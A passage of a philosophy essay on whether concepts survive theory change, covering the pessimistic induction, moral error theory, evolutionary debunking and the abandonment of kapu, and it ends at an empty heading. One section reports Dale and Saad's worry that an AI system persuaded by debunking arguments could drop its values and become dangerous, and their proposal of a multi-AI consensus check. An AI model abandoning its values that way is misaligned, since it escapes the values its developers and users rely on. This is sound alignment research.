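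Even an accurate ratio would be easy to misread. Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that most successful theories could be false even if success were a good sign of truth. We can illustrate this with 1,000 imaginary theories, using figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Suppose 20 are true and all of those succeed, while 5 per cent of the 980 false ones, or 49, also succeed. Then only 20 of the 69 successful theories, or 29 per cent, are true. But success still raises a theory's chance of being true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. Similarly, a feature could greatly improve a concept's chances of survival even if people had dropped most of the concepts that had it.

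### Surviving parts and recent theories

Stathis Psillos replied to Laudan in the 1990s that a theory's success does not support all of its parts equally. We should ask which assumptions a successful prediction needed. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound, for example, needed two specific heats of air, but not the assumption that heat is a fluid. If the assumptions needed for successful predictions have usually survived, Laudan's list gives less reason for pessimism about current theories.

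Kyle Stanford (2003) called such defences of realism Pyrrhic victories. He later argued that the method is bound to favour realism, because we use today's theory to decide both which parts of the old one were true and which parts made it successful. Psillos answers that we can often identify the source of a success without hindsight. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein could see that Newton's law of attraction was responsible for this before he had his own theory, and he insisted that his new theory recover the law as a limiting case.

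Psillos seems right about this example, but he is arguing that parts of theories are true. Physicists kept Laplace's arithmetic even though they dropped the concept of caloric. So even if Psillos were right about every theory on the list, we would not know how often concepts survive.

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, objected that the examples are too old. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. He estimates that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5 per cent. Between 1600 and 1915, theories of light changed at least four times while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. Scientists now publish more than 6 million a year, so if theories still changed as often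 per article, we should see a revolution every other month. Instead, the most successful theories, such as evolution and the periodic table, have been stable for decades.

Brad Wray replied that someone could have made the same argument in 1890 or 1950, and that scientists later gave up many of the theories accepted then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the argument is stronger now, because the evidence for general relativity is far better than the evidence for crystal spheres was. Fahrbach admits that he has no exact measure of success, so it is hard to rule out that he picked his theories because they were stable.

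His most useful idea here is to judge a concept by how often it has been tested rather than by how old it is. The concept of harm is very old, but that means little unless people have had ways to find out they were wrong about harm.

### Drawing theories at random

Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, proposed using random samples instead of hand-picked cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 theories, drew a random sample of 40, and classed 72 per cent of the sample as accepted, 15 per cent as abandoned and 12 per cent as debated.

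He then used a larger pool for *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", which gave him 1,046 entries. He drew 40 with a random number generator and sorted them himself:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | Atom, enzyme, photon, oxidation |
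| Abandoned | 3 | Ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | Superstrings, multiverse, preons, supermembrane, jumping genes |

Mizrahi concluded that the supposed graveyard of theories may be no more than "a small plot".

His method is better than Laudan's because other people can repeat it, but it has faults. Modern dictionaries of chemistry and physics mostly explain terms still in use, so although phlogiston and caloric have entries, many less famous failures probably do not. The 32 accepted posits are also not independent. They include ion, ion pair, ion atmosphere, counterion and radical ion, and a chemist who gave up ions would have to give up the other four too.

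The sorting is also doubtful. Epigenesis is the view that an embryo's organs form gradually instead of being there from the start, and biologists today think it is broadly right. Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering jumping genes, which can move around the genome. Correcting these two cases would make the results more optimistic, but two doubtful classifications out of 40 show that more than one person needs to sort the cases.

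Mizrahi also searched journal articles from the early 1980s onwards. In samples of 50 search results, he found 32 current posits in the life sciences and 42 in physics, which he compared with Laudan's twelve abandoned ones. This comparison shows very little, because recent articles mostly discuss what scientists believe now, however many theories their predecessors gave up.

### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

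Stanford set out his own argument for pessimism in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, describe it as an induction about theorists rather than theories. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of.
2. This is reliable only if they have thought of all the serious rivals.
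3. In the past they repeatedly failed to do so. Later scientists accepted theories that fitted the old evidence about as well, but that nobody had conceived of earlier.
4. So today's scientists have probably missed serious rivals too.

Heredity is one of Stanford's main examples. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the eggs and sperm. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because the same inherited material shaped them both.

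Philosophers disagree about how far Stanford's argument extends. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) takes it to cover every scientific field and period, while *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* limits it to the most fundamental ones. A passage from Stanford's book, quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, favours the narrower reading because it is about "our fundamental theories of nature". Stanford did not mean to cast doubt on everyday objects.

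If the argument extends to theories of human beings, the best future account of harm may be one that nobody has thought of yet. But old concepts can survive a surprising theory. Darwin did not foresee modern genetics, and people still believe that children inherit traits from their parents. The argument is a reason to be less confident in any forecast, including the forecast that everyday concepts will be eliminated.

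### What a hand-picked list distorts

Laudan's problem also affects any list of concepts. Famous failures get onto such lists too easily. When Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers compiled new lists of 13 and 20 successful but false theories, both lists began with caloric and phlogiston. Such selection can make survival look much rarer than it is. If dropped concepts are six times as likely as surviving ones to be listed, a list on which 60 per cent survived could come from a population in which 90 per cent did.

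People also overlook concepts that survived without any fuss. Botanists found that trees are not a single branch of the plant family, because many separate lineages became tall and woody. Physiologists traced hunger partly to hormones such as ghrelin, which researchers identified in 1999. Geneticists worked out what parents pass on to their children. People went on talking about trees, hunger and parents, and philosophers of science had little reason to write about it. (The concept of a parent may have fragmented slightly, since one woman can now supply the egg and another give birth.)

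A hypothetical example shows how much these omissions could matter. Suppose we choose ten concepts and find that six survived. We start with a uniform prior, which means that before looking we treat every survival rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After six survivals and four failures, the relative probability of a survival rate p is:

p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴

The average of this distribution is 7/12, or 58 per cent, and its middle 95 per cent runs from 31 to 83 per cent. So even if we had drawn the ten concepts at random, we could not be confident that most concepts survive.

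Now suppose we find 30 more concepts that we had overlooked:

| Hypothetical sample | Survived | 95% interval for the survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Plus 30 unnoticed survivors | 36 of 40 | 77–96% |
| Plus 20 unnoticed survivors and 10 forgotten failures | 26 of 40 | 49–78% |

The larger samples give narrower intervals, but that does not make them more trustworthy, because the intervals account only for chance in which cases were sampled. If we searched for concepts that survived, as in the second row, we have replaced one biased sample with another.

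A single survival rate can also mislead when it mixes theorists' posits with folk concepts. Suppose the original ten included six folk concepts, five of which survived, and four posits, one of which survived. The survival rates are then 83 per cent for folk concepts and 25 per cent for posits, so the overall rate of 60 per cent is a poor guide to either group. Laudan's examples are mostly posits, and Mizrahi's dictionaries contain the vocabulary of science, so neither provides much evidence about folk concepts.

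### Which population harm belongs to

Harm is a folk concept in daily use, like water and hunger, and judged by those cases it will probably survive. But people also use it to condemn one another, which makes it more like witch, a concept that was dropped. An insurer has a similar problem with a smoker who runs marathons, because smokers tend to die young and marathon runners tend not to. To decide how much weight to give each fact, the insurer has to know what smoking and running do to the body. Likewise, we can't choose the right comparison for harm without some idea of why concepts survive.

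Perhaps, too, no set of past cases is quite the right comparison for harm, wellbeing and fairness. Botanists could find out what trees are without deciding whether anyone has a reason to plant one. Histories like that are better evidence about the descriptive side of harm, such as injury and illness, than about how harm should affect what we do.

A fair sample would help with the descriptive side. Researchers could start with a source older than most of the theories in question, such as an English dictionary from the 1750s, which would include both "witch" and "water". They would draw nouns at random, count closely related ones only once, and exclude any that no deeper theory yet covers. Before checking what became of each concept, they would record whether it was a folk concept, a posit or a value concept, and whether it had the features that supposedly help concepts survive. Several judges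 who did not know the hypothesis would then sort the concepts into the five outcomes and report how often they disagreed.

A sample of about a hundred concepts would be enough to estimate the overall survival rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Few of these would be value concepts, so researchers would need a separate sample of those, perhaps from old law books and sermons.

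## Moral error theory and evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers think we can tell whether moral concepts refer to anything by looking at what people assume when they use them, without sampling past cases. They hold that anyone who calls an act wrong assumes something false about the world, so no act is ever wrong, just as no metal ever contained phlogiston. John Mackie named this view moral error theory and defended it in his 1977 book *Ethics*. Other philosophers use evolution to argue for a weaker conclusion, that our moral beliefs are unjustified whether or not they are true.

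### Mackie's argument

*The Myth of Morality* (Joyce 2001) explains Mackie's starting point with everyday uses of "good". A good car meets the requirements of drivers, and a good chess move meets the requirements of someone trying to win. According to Mackie, a morally good act is supposed to meet a requirement that nobody has imposed and that would still apply if everyone stopped caring about it. He thought no such requirements exist.

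Mackie sometimes put the point in terms of reasons, and Joyce develops it in that form. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If you morally ought to do something, you ought to do it whatever you want.
2. If you morally ought to do something, you have a reason to do it.
3. So if you morally ought to do something, you have a reason to do it whatever you want.
4. Nobody has reasons of that kind.
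5. So nobody morally ought to do anything.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what people mean by moral words. A murderer doesn't escape the ban on murder by explaining that he enjoys killing, which supports premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* argues for premise 2. If that premise were false, someone could say "I know this is wrong, but I have no reason to avoid doing wrong" without making a mistake.

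Premise 4 is about the world. Mackie found reasons that are independent of all a person's aims too strange to believe in, but there is also a less dismissive argument against them. A thirsty man has a reason to walk to the tap because he wants a drink, and it is easy to see how wanting it gives him that reason. If all reasons for action work like this, nobody has the kind Mackie rejected.

Critics reply that reasons for belief don't work like this. Someone who sees smoke coming from their house has a reason to believe it is on fire, even if they would prefer not to believe it. An error theorist can answer that reasons for belief are a separate matter. Bart Streumer's *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) rejects reasons for belief as well. Streumer concludes that nobody can fully believe his theory, because it implies that there is no reason to believe it, but he still thinks it is true.

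Jonas Olson examined several of Mackie's objections in 2014 and thought only the one about reasons succeeds. He compares morality with chess. A bishop may not move straight ahead, whatever the player wants, but saying so only reports the rules, and nobody has to care about them. Olson thinks people who call cruelty wrong mean more than that some set of rules forbids it.

Mackie also argued from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* gives the example of two cultures that disagree about monogamy. Mackie thought it more likely that each culture approves of the way it already lives than that one of them is better at detecting moral facts. This argument is weaker, because many moral disagreements, including the one over witch trials, come from disagreements about nonmoral facts.

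Moral error theory also assumes that moral judgements are claims. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is only expressing disapproval, much as if they had said "stealing!" in a special tone of voice. If so, the speaker has made no claim and cannot be in error. Joyce answers that people use moral sentences just as they use factual ones. They wonder whether stealing is wrong, give evidence, and say things like "if stealing is wrong, then getting your brother to steal is wrong". A cry of disapproval would make no sense after "if". Storytellers also use factual sentences without claiming they are true, but they readily admit that Sherlock Holmes didn't exist, and few people say anything similar about right and wrong.

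### Non-negotiable commitments

People can have false beliefs about real things, as they did about planets. So even if premises 1 and 2 describe what people believe about morality, it does not follow that nothing is morally wrong. Error theorists also need to claim that belief in these special reasons is a non-negotiable part of moral concepts, so that someone who gave it up would no longer be talking about morality.

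Joyce explains the idea with phlogiston and with *tapu*, a Polynesian concept that European explorers met in the Pacific. Something tapu carried a kind of pollution. People could pick it up by touch and remove it with rituals, usually washing. The islanders agreed about which acts were tapu, but Joyce thinks that nothing is tapu, because there is no such pollution. Chemists also agreed about phlogiston, and could point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping from it.

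He suggests translation as a test of which beliefs are non-negotiable. Suppose we meet people who explain burning by something they call "schmogiston", but who deny that it is stored in bodies and released when they burn. If we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", the belief about storage and release is non-negotiable. Similarly, the explorers could have translated "tapu" as "morally forbidden" if the islanders had merely had different views about which acts were forbidden, but the islanders' belief in pollution ruled out that translation.

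The test is hard to apply in advance. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", and many nineteenth-century chemists thought of atoms as indivisible. In 1850 they might well have refused to use "atom" to translate a foreign word for tiny, divisible units of the elements. But after J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897, physicists concluded that atoms have parts and kept the concept. Joyce says his test is not a practical way to decide cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have no agreed method for doing so.

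We can still try the test on "wrong" by imagining people who use a word to condemn cruelty and broken promises, to bring up their children, and to express guilt. They also think that someone with no concern for others may have no reason to avoid what the word condemns. Most of us would probably translate the word as "wrong" and say that these people had an unusual theory of wrongness. Our reaction to Moral Twin Earth supports this, since we translate its inhabitants' moral words according to what they use them for. If so, the belief in special reasons is negotiable, and the error theorist has shown only that morality is not what many people thought. But an error theorist could reply that we would translate the word as "wrong" only because we were tacitly assuming that these people treat it as having more authority than their theory allows.

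Joyce also considers whether morality is committed to the claim that anyone who judges an act to be obligatory must feel at least some motivation to do it. He rejects the claim with examples of thoroughly evil characters. Shakespeare's Aaron, in *Titus Andronicus*, dies repenting of any good deed he may have done, and he seems to know what is good and be put off by it. Joyce concludes that the link is false, but he doubts that morality ever depended on it. David Brink inferred from the link's falsity that morality was never committed to it, which Joyce says begs the question. By the same reasoning, we could infer that chemists never believed phlogiston was stored in bodies, since none is.

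### Keeping the concept without the special reasons

Railton accepts that there are no reasons independent of what people want, but rejects premise 2. He defines a morally right act, roughly, as one that fully informed and rational people would approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally. An act can be right in this sense even if someone with selfish enough desires has no reason to do it.

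He compares this with logic. Suppose a man has confused his memories of two old acquaintances, so that two of his beliefs contradict each other. He may have no reason to spend a week looking for the mistake, since it will probably never matter. But the beliefs still contradict each other, whatever he wants.

A proposed definition of this kind has to pass the two tests mentioned at the start: people must still be able to use the word as before, and the definition must contribute to theories supported by evidence. Railton thinks his definition passes the first because people often want to know whether they can justify their conduct to others as well as to themselves. For the second, he offers a theory of how moral rules change. A society that disregards a group's interests risks unrest, which puts pressure on it to take those interests into account. He therefore expects rules against violence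 and theft, which protect nearly everyone, to become established earlier than rules against slavery or caste, because powerful people benefit from those practices. He admits that this history is sketchy and one-sided.

Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, argues that the definition fails the second test. If rightness depends on what imaginary, fully informed people would approve of, it can't cause a riot, because imaginary approval has no effects. If rightness is instead whatever feature of an act would win their approval, we can probably describe that feature without the word "right". For example, a historian can cite hunger and exclusion to explain a revolt. Sinclair suggests that Railton could drop the test.

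The tests are useful together, however. Suppose someone defined a witch as a person whom neighbours accuse of witchcraft. Sociologists could build good theories with that definition, and there would certainly be witches. But villagers used "witch" to accuse people of doing harm by magic, and calling someone a witch in the new sense would only report that they had been accused. The definition passes the second test but fails the first, so it gives us no reason to say that witches exist.

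A reduction can also count against the thing it explains. In the 1960s some chemists thought they had found a new form of water, polywater, which was thicker than ordinary water and boiled at a higher temperature. It turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, contrasts this with the reduction of water to H2O, which made people more confident that water exists. He also describes a freighter that was thought to be jinxed because it kept having bizarre collisions. An accidental cross-connection in its steering turned out to explain the collisions, but nobody would conclude that jinxes exist and are wiring faults.

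In a footnote to that paper, Railton considers an objection to the view that a person's good consists in happiness. The critic says that a person's good is supposed to be something reason commands them to pursue, so anyone who leaves out the command has changed the subject. Railton replies on the view's behalf that this idea may belong to philosophers more than to ordinary speakers. If it implies that nothing is good for anyone, we should want strong evidence that people mean it.

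That is a good reply when the meaning of a word is in doubt. We can be much surer that a burn is bad for a child than that "bad for" refers to commands of reason. The same reply would not have justified villagers' firm belief in witches, because everyone agreed that a witch must have magical powers.

Lewis thought that, strictly speaking, a value would have to meet an impossible condition. In 1989 he proposed an imperfect candidate for what a value is. On his account, something is a value if we would want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as we could. People can therefore be wrong about what is valuable, since they may not have imagined it well. The candidate is imperfect because different things would have been values if human psychology had been different, and many people think that real values could not depend on us in this way.

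Lewis said we could react by announcing that philosophy has uncovered a terrible secret, by keeping quiet for public safety, or by continuing to use "value" for the imperfect candidate. He preferred to keep the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may be no fact about whether error theorists or their opponents are right. That is plausible if the two sides disagree only about what deserves the name. Mackie and Lewis did agree about a great deal, but many defenders of morality believe in the special reasons that Mackie rejected, so their disagreement with him is about more than a name.

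The description of "good" also need not fit just one thing. Sinhababu (2018), in *Ethical Reductionism*, compares goodness with jade, which is either jadeite or nephrite. If pleasure, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are all good, goodness may be just having any of these features. Sinhababu's example is that a brother who wants phlogiston has to be disappointed, but a sister who wants a jade necklace does not. So showing that goodness divides into several kinds would not support error theory.

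### What error theorists would do next

Philosophers who accept the theory disagree about what to do with moral language:

| Proposal | What people would do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition (Ian Hinckfuss, Richard Garner) | Stop making moral judgements and discuss what they want and what will happen | Moral judgements may help people to cooperate |
| Fiction (Joyce) | Keep talking and thinking in moral terms, without believing them | A fiction may not hold up against strong temptation |
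| Conservation (Olson) | Keep their moral beliefs in daily life, and remember the error when doing philosophy | They would hold beliefs that they themselves think are false |
| Substitution | Replace moral concepts with similar ones that do not assume special reasons | It may be hard to distinguish from Railton's proposal |

Abolitionists think that moral talk does more harm than people usually recognise. Hinckfuss argued in 1987 that it props up elites and makes conflicts harder to settle, because people who think they are fighting for what is right are less willing to compromise.

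Joyce thinks a fiction could be useful because people are bad at acting on their long-term interests. He gives the example of someone who has decided to do fifty sit-ups a day. Doing forty-nine would make little difference, but someone who lets himself think so will soon be doing twenty. He does better if he tells himself that he *must* do fifty, although he would admit, if pressed, that this isn't true. In the same way, moral thoughts could help people resist the temptation to cheat.

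The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* quotes Crispin Wright's objection that error theorists leave moral talk in "bad faith" unless they say more. These proposals are attempts to say more. Conservation seems the most vulnerable to his objection, because people would go on believing what they have good reason to reject. Substitution avoids the objection, but it could lead to the same practice that Railton recommends. A substitutionist would describe the change as replacing an empty concept of wrongness, while Railton would describe it as improving our understanding of a real one.

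Many evaluations would survive under any of these proposals. Mackie accepted that a judge at a sheepdog trial can award the prize correctly or incorrectly, given the standards for such trials. Similarly, a court's decision can be unfair according to the law, and a drug can damage someone's liver. An error theorist can accept these facts and deny only that they give a reason to people who do not care about them. Error theory is therefore less of a threat to a concept of harm that is mostly about injury than to a concept of fairness that is mostly about what people owe one another.

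### The burning cat and the proton

Another challenge concerns what explains our moral beliefs. In 1977 Gilbert Harman asked us to imagine turning a corner and seeing some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. We see at once that this is wrong. He compared this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We would normally explain the physicist's thought by mentioning the proton, since it made the trail. But we need only mention what the children did and how we were brought up to explain why we think they are doing wrong, so the wrongness itself seems unnecessary to the explanation.

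Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people often explain events by moral facts. One of his examples is the rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. The historian Bernard DeVoto blamed the rescue's failings partly on the worthless character of Selim Woodworth, the naval officer in charge. Sturgeon also asked whether we would still have believed that an act was wrong if it had not been wrong. The children's act would have had to be quite different not to be wrong. If they had been giving the cat a bath, for instance, we would not have thought they were doing wrong. So the wrongness does seem to affect what we believe.

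Sturgeon's test assumes that burning cats for fun is wrong. He defended this assumption by pointing out that the physicist also relies on a theory, about how protons behave in cloud chambers. But a witch-hunter could use the same defence, since his theory implies that the cow would have lived if the old woman had not been a witch. The witch-hunter had no success in predicting which cows would die, so the question is whether moral explanations add anything to non-moral ones.

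Sinhababu thinks that moral properties do not explain anything if they are something over and above the properties that sciences such as psychology study. In that case, he thinks, error theorists can fairly call moral explanations pseudoscientific. His solution is to identify moral properties with properties that those sciences study. If goodness were pleasure, it would explain whatever pleasure explains. This answers Harman only for someone who already has grounds for the identification, and those grounds can't all come from psychology.

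### Evolution and moral belief

The evolutionary versions give a fuller account of where moral beliefs come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example of Joyce's in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. This doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia. But you no longer have any reason to think the belief is true, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

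In a 2006 book, Joyce argued that natural selection has worked rather like the pill:

1. People make moral judgements because of an innate capacity that evolved by helping our ancestors to cooperate.
2. We can explain why it evolved without assuming that any moral judgement is true.
3. If we can fully explain a belief without assuming that it is true, and have no independent evidence for it, then we are not justified in holding it.
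4. We have no independent evidence for our moral beliefs.
5. So we are not justified in holding them.

Premise 1 is a hypothesis about prehistory, and biologists disagree about how much of morality is innate. Premise 4 rules out the sort of evidence Railton hopes to find. If moral facts are facts about people's interests, we can study them, and an account of how cooperation evolved may even include them.

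Sharon Street's argument, also from 2006, does not depend on people having a special capacity for morality. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they should look after their children, for example, and parents who thought so left more descendants. Darwin suggested that if people had been raised like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

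Street then presents a dilemma to realists, meaning people who believe that facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. They can say that selection had nothing to do with those facts, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to the right values, like reaching Bermuda in a boat left to the winds and tides. Or they can say that selection favoured people who recognised the true values. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a poor one. The help that devoted parents gave their children explains why they left more descendants, and saying that their devotion was also correct adds nothing to the explanation.

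Street concludes that we should reject realism and keep value. If what is valuable for us depends on what we value, perhaps after careful thought, it is no coincidence that we tend to be right about what is valuable.

Some realists reply that a third factor connects our values with the truth. David Enoch's 2010 version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive, so their values were roughly right, even though those values and the truth about value did not influence each other.

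Enoch's reply explains how our values could be correct without a coincidence. Its weakness is that it defends our value judgements by assuming one of them, that survival is good. Creatures that had evolved to admire suffering could defend their values just as well by assuming that suffering is good. Realists answer that we have to trust some of our beliefs to check any of them, and that we cannot show that our eyes are reliable without using our senses. But different senses can contradict one another, and other people can check what we see. Enoch's argument provides no comparable test of the assumption that survival is good.

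Dale and Saad note a more general worry, raised by Guy Kahane and Selim Berker, that debunking arguments prove too much. Natural selection shaped all our mental capacities, so if an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs, it might discredit other beliefs too. The usual answer is that evolutionary explanations of eyesight assume it is mostly accurate. Our ancestors did better if they saw a lion when there was one. Mathematics is harder to defend this way. Someone who sees one lion go behind a bush, and then another, is better off concluding that two lions are there. But Justin Clarke-Doane argued in 2012 that we can explain this advantage by mentioning only the lions, without supposing that numbers exist.

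Debunkers also rely on principles about when a belief is justified, and these too came from evolved brains. So the objection is strongest against an argument that targets everything not directly tied to survival. Narrower arguments are easier to defend. Dale and Saad list several, including Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's 2012 argument that evolution undermines selfish values but not concern for everyone's wellbeing. But narrow arguments cannot lead to error theory, because they leave some value judgements in place and often depend on them.

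### Beliefs, objectivity and concepts

A debunking argument can have any of three targets, and they matter very differently for the survival of a concept.

Debunking arguments are most often aimed at a set of beliefs. If you learn about the pill, you should stop relying on your belief about Australia, but you have no reason to doubt that baobabs exist or to stop using the concept of a baobab. You could still use it to look the trees up in a botany book. Likewise, suppose people think harm to strangers matters less than harm to their relatives only because their ancestors benefited from thinking so. That would be a reason to reconsider how much harm to strangers matters. It would not suggest that strangers cannot be harmed, and we would need the concept of harm to reconsider.

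Street argues against objectivity, the idea that facts about value hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Debunkers can explain why people would believe in objectivity even if it were false. For example, a rule against stealing probably works better if people think they can't escape it by changing their minds. If the explanation is right, the fact that morality seems objective is poor evidence that it is. If objectivity is a negotiable part of moral concepts, people can keep those concepts and revise their theory of them, as Street proposes, but otherwise the result is error theory.

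It is unclear whether most people believe morality is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experiments on the subject seem to have tested whether people think the same moral rules apply to everyone, which is a different question. It also mentions that people are reluctant to adopt a moral view just because an expert holds it, although they readily defer to geologists about the movement of continents. This would be odd if they thought moral facts were like geological ones. Since belief in moral objectivity is so hard to detect, it seems unlikely to be non-negotiable.

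The third target is the concept itself. Queloz (2023) argues in *Debunking Concepts* that we can debunk beliefs without debunking the concepts they use, and debunk concepts without debunking any particular belief. "Unladylike" may illustrate the second possibility. A girl who whistled in the street in 1900 broke the standards for ladies, so the belief that she was being unladylike was true. But someone who learns how those standards kept women out of public life may decide to stop judging people in such terms.

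This reason for dropping a concept doesn't depend on whether the concept refers to anything. To show that a concept is empty, we have to show that nothing meets its requirements or comes close enough, and its history alone can't show that. Even for witches, learning that people made accusations out of fear and envy was not enough, because the accusations could still have been true. People also had to conclude that nobody could kill by cursing. A debunking argument about harm would have to be combined with an argument of Mackie's kind before it could threaten the concept.

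### Values for AI systems

Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. Developers might align AI with human preferences, the result of a procedure such as a vote, or a moral standard such as benefiting all sentient beings. Debunking arguments are relevant to all three. For instance, if people's bias towards their own group evolved and doesn't track any moral truth, there may be a case for excluding preferences based on it from the vote.

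The most sweeping arguments would leave developers with nothing to aim for. Building a system that acts on whatever moral theory is true would not help, because the decision to build it also rests on a value judgement, and these arguments apply to all value judgements. Even on views like Street's, where moral facts depend on what people would value after careful reflection, evidence about evolution might show that such reflection would lead people to drop some of their present values.

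Dale and Saad also expect capable AI systems to come across debunking arguments, and think these systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A system that wrongly abandoned a value could become dangerous, whereas responding correctly to these arguments would not make an otherwise dangerous system safe. They propose giving power to a group of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all members agreed. If an argument misled one member, it might not convince the others, and the group would then do nothing. They concede that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the system is driving a car on a motorway.

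## Value concepts that have already been lost or reinterpreted

People have already given up some value concepts and greatly changed others. Historians can describe fewer of these cases than of abandoned theories, but these concepts are more like harm and fairness than phlogiston is.

### The end of the kapu

Kapu is the Hawaiian form of tapu, the Polynesian concept that Joyce compares with phlogiston. Kapu rules governed worship, fishing and the treatment of chiefs. One of the most important forbade men and women to eat together and denied women certain foods, which Hawaiians offered to male gods or regarded as aspects of those gods. Under King Kamehameha I, the penalty for breaking the rules was death.

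People customarily broke the kapu freely while mourning a king, and the Punahou Bulletin's *Ending the Kapu* explains that the next king then had a duty to reinstate it. When Kamehameha died in May 1819, his son Liholiho (Kamehameha II) did not reinstate it. Rhodes and Greene's *Overview of Hawaiian History* describes a feast about six months later, with separate tables for men and women. The young king, who had been drinking to settle his nerves, ordered his attendants to carry forbidden food to the women's table, then sat down there and ate. Several chiefs followed his example. With the high priest's agreement, the king ordered the destruction of the temples and images throughout the kingdom. The first Christian missionaries did not settle there until the following year.

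Alasdair MacIntyre used this episode in *After Virtue* (1981) to explain what he thought was wrong with modern morality. When Captain Cook's sailors asked why men and women could not eat together, Polynesians told them that it was taboo, but the sailors learned little about what that meant. MacIntyre suggests that the Polynesians no longer knew. On his account, taboo rules start out as part of a wider set of beliefs that makes sense of them. Once people have lost those beliefs, the rules look arbitrary, and a king can abolish them as easily as Kamehameha II did. MacIntyre thinks we have likewise lost the beliefs that made sense of "good" and "obligatory". He imagines Polynesian philosophers arguing over whether "taboo" names a special property or only expresses disapproval, and says they would all miss the point, because nobody can understand the word without knowing its history.

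The Hawaiian evidence supports MacIntyre only in part. The website Images of Old Hawaiʻi quotes the Hawaiian historian Samuel Kamakau, who clearly explained that the eating rules separated what anyone could have from what belonged to the gods. Cook's sailors may have known too little of the language to understand this. Abolition was not all that easy either. Liholiho's cousin Kekuaokalani, whom Kamehameha had made keeper of the war god, led an armed revolt, which the king's better-armed troops defeated in battle. A few years later, people found more than a hundred images hidden in mountain caves, and missionaries reported in 1826 that many Hawaiians still worshipped in secret. MacIntyre also says that abolition had little effect on society, but Rhodes and Greene describe less organised planting and probably more overfishing once kapu no longer protected the fish.

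Kapu may also not have been empty in the way phlogiston was. If it was a kind of pollution, as Joyce thinks, nothing was ever kapu. But a new king could restore the kapu after a period of mourning, which makes it look partly like a legal status. If it was a legal status, pork really was kapu for women in 1818, just as a road can be closed to traffic, and Liholiho repealed a rule rather than discovering there had never been one.

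### "Ought" without a lawgiver

MacIntyre was developing an argument about the word "ought" from Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). Anscombe accepts the word's ordinary use, as when we say that a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. But she argues that "ought" also came to mean being bound, as if by law, because Jews, Stoics and Christians believed that God requires people to be virtuous. Many people later stopped believing in such a law but went on saying "morally ought" with the same solemn emphasis. Anscombe compares this to people still calling one another criminals after abolishing and forgetting criminal law and its courts.

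Anscombe, a Catholic, believed in a divine lawgiver, but she was addressing philosophers who did not. She advised them to drop the moral "ought" and use words such as "unjust", as Aristotle had done. Her view differs from moral error theory, which holds that the claim "we morally ought to keep promises" is false. Anscombe thinks the "ought" in that claim has no real content when an unbeliever makes it.

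In *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, Pigden objects that the ordinary "ought" is too weak to replace the moral one. If my lawnmower needs oil, it follows only that I ought to oil it if I want to use it. If people who leave without paying get a bad reputation, it follows at most that they ought to do it discreetly. Anscombe hoped to show that people need virtues such as justice, and that anyone who understood their own needs would therefore want to be just. Pigden replies that many scoundrels prosper. Anscombe's ally Peter Geach said that men need virtues as bees need stings, but a bee may die from stinging and would be better off if other bees did it instead.

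Pigden's objection shows that we would lose a lot by dropping the moral "ought", but not that the word makes sense. Stephen Darwall's 2006 account of obligation suggests a more direct reply to Anscombe. He argued that moral obligations are what people have the standing to demand of one another, so their authority need not come from God. His account also weakens Anscombe's comparison with criminals, because people who no longer believe in divine law still accuse, apologise, make excuses and forgive, and so have kept much of the practice that gave the word its use.

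Anscombe thought Protestants had largely given up the idea of divine law by the time of the Reformation. If she was right, people had been using the moral "ought" without its original basis for about four centuries when she wrote. Since they kept using the word to argue, and often changed their minds, it seems more likely that it acquired a new basis, or never depended entirely on the old one, than that it had no content.

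### Honour after the duel

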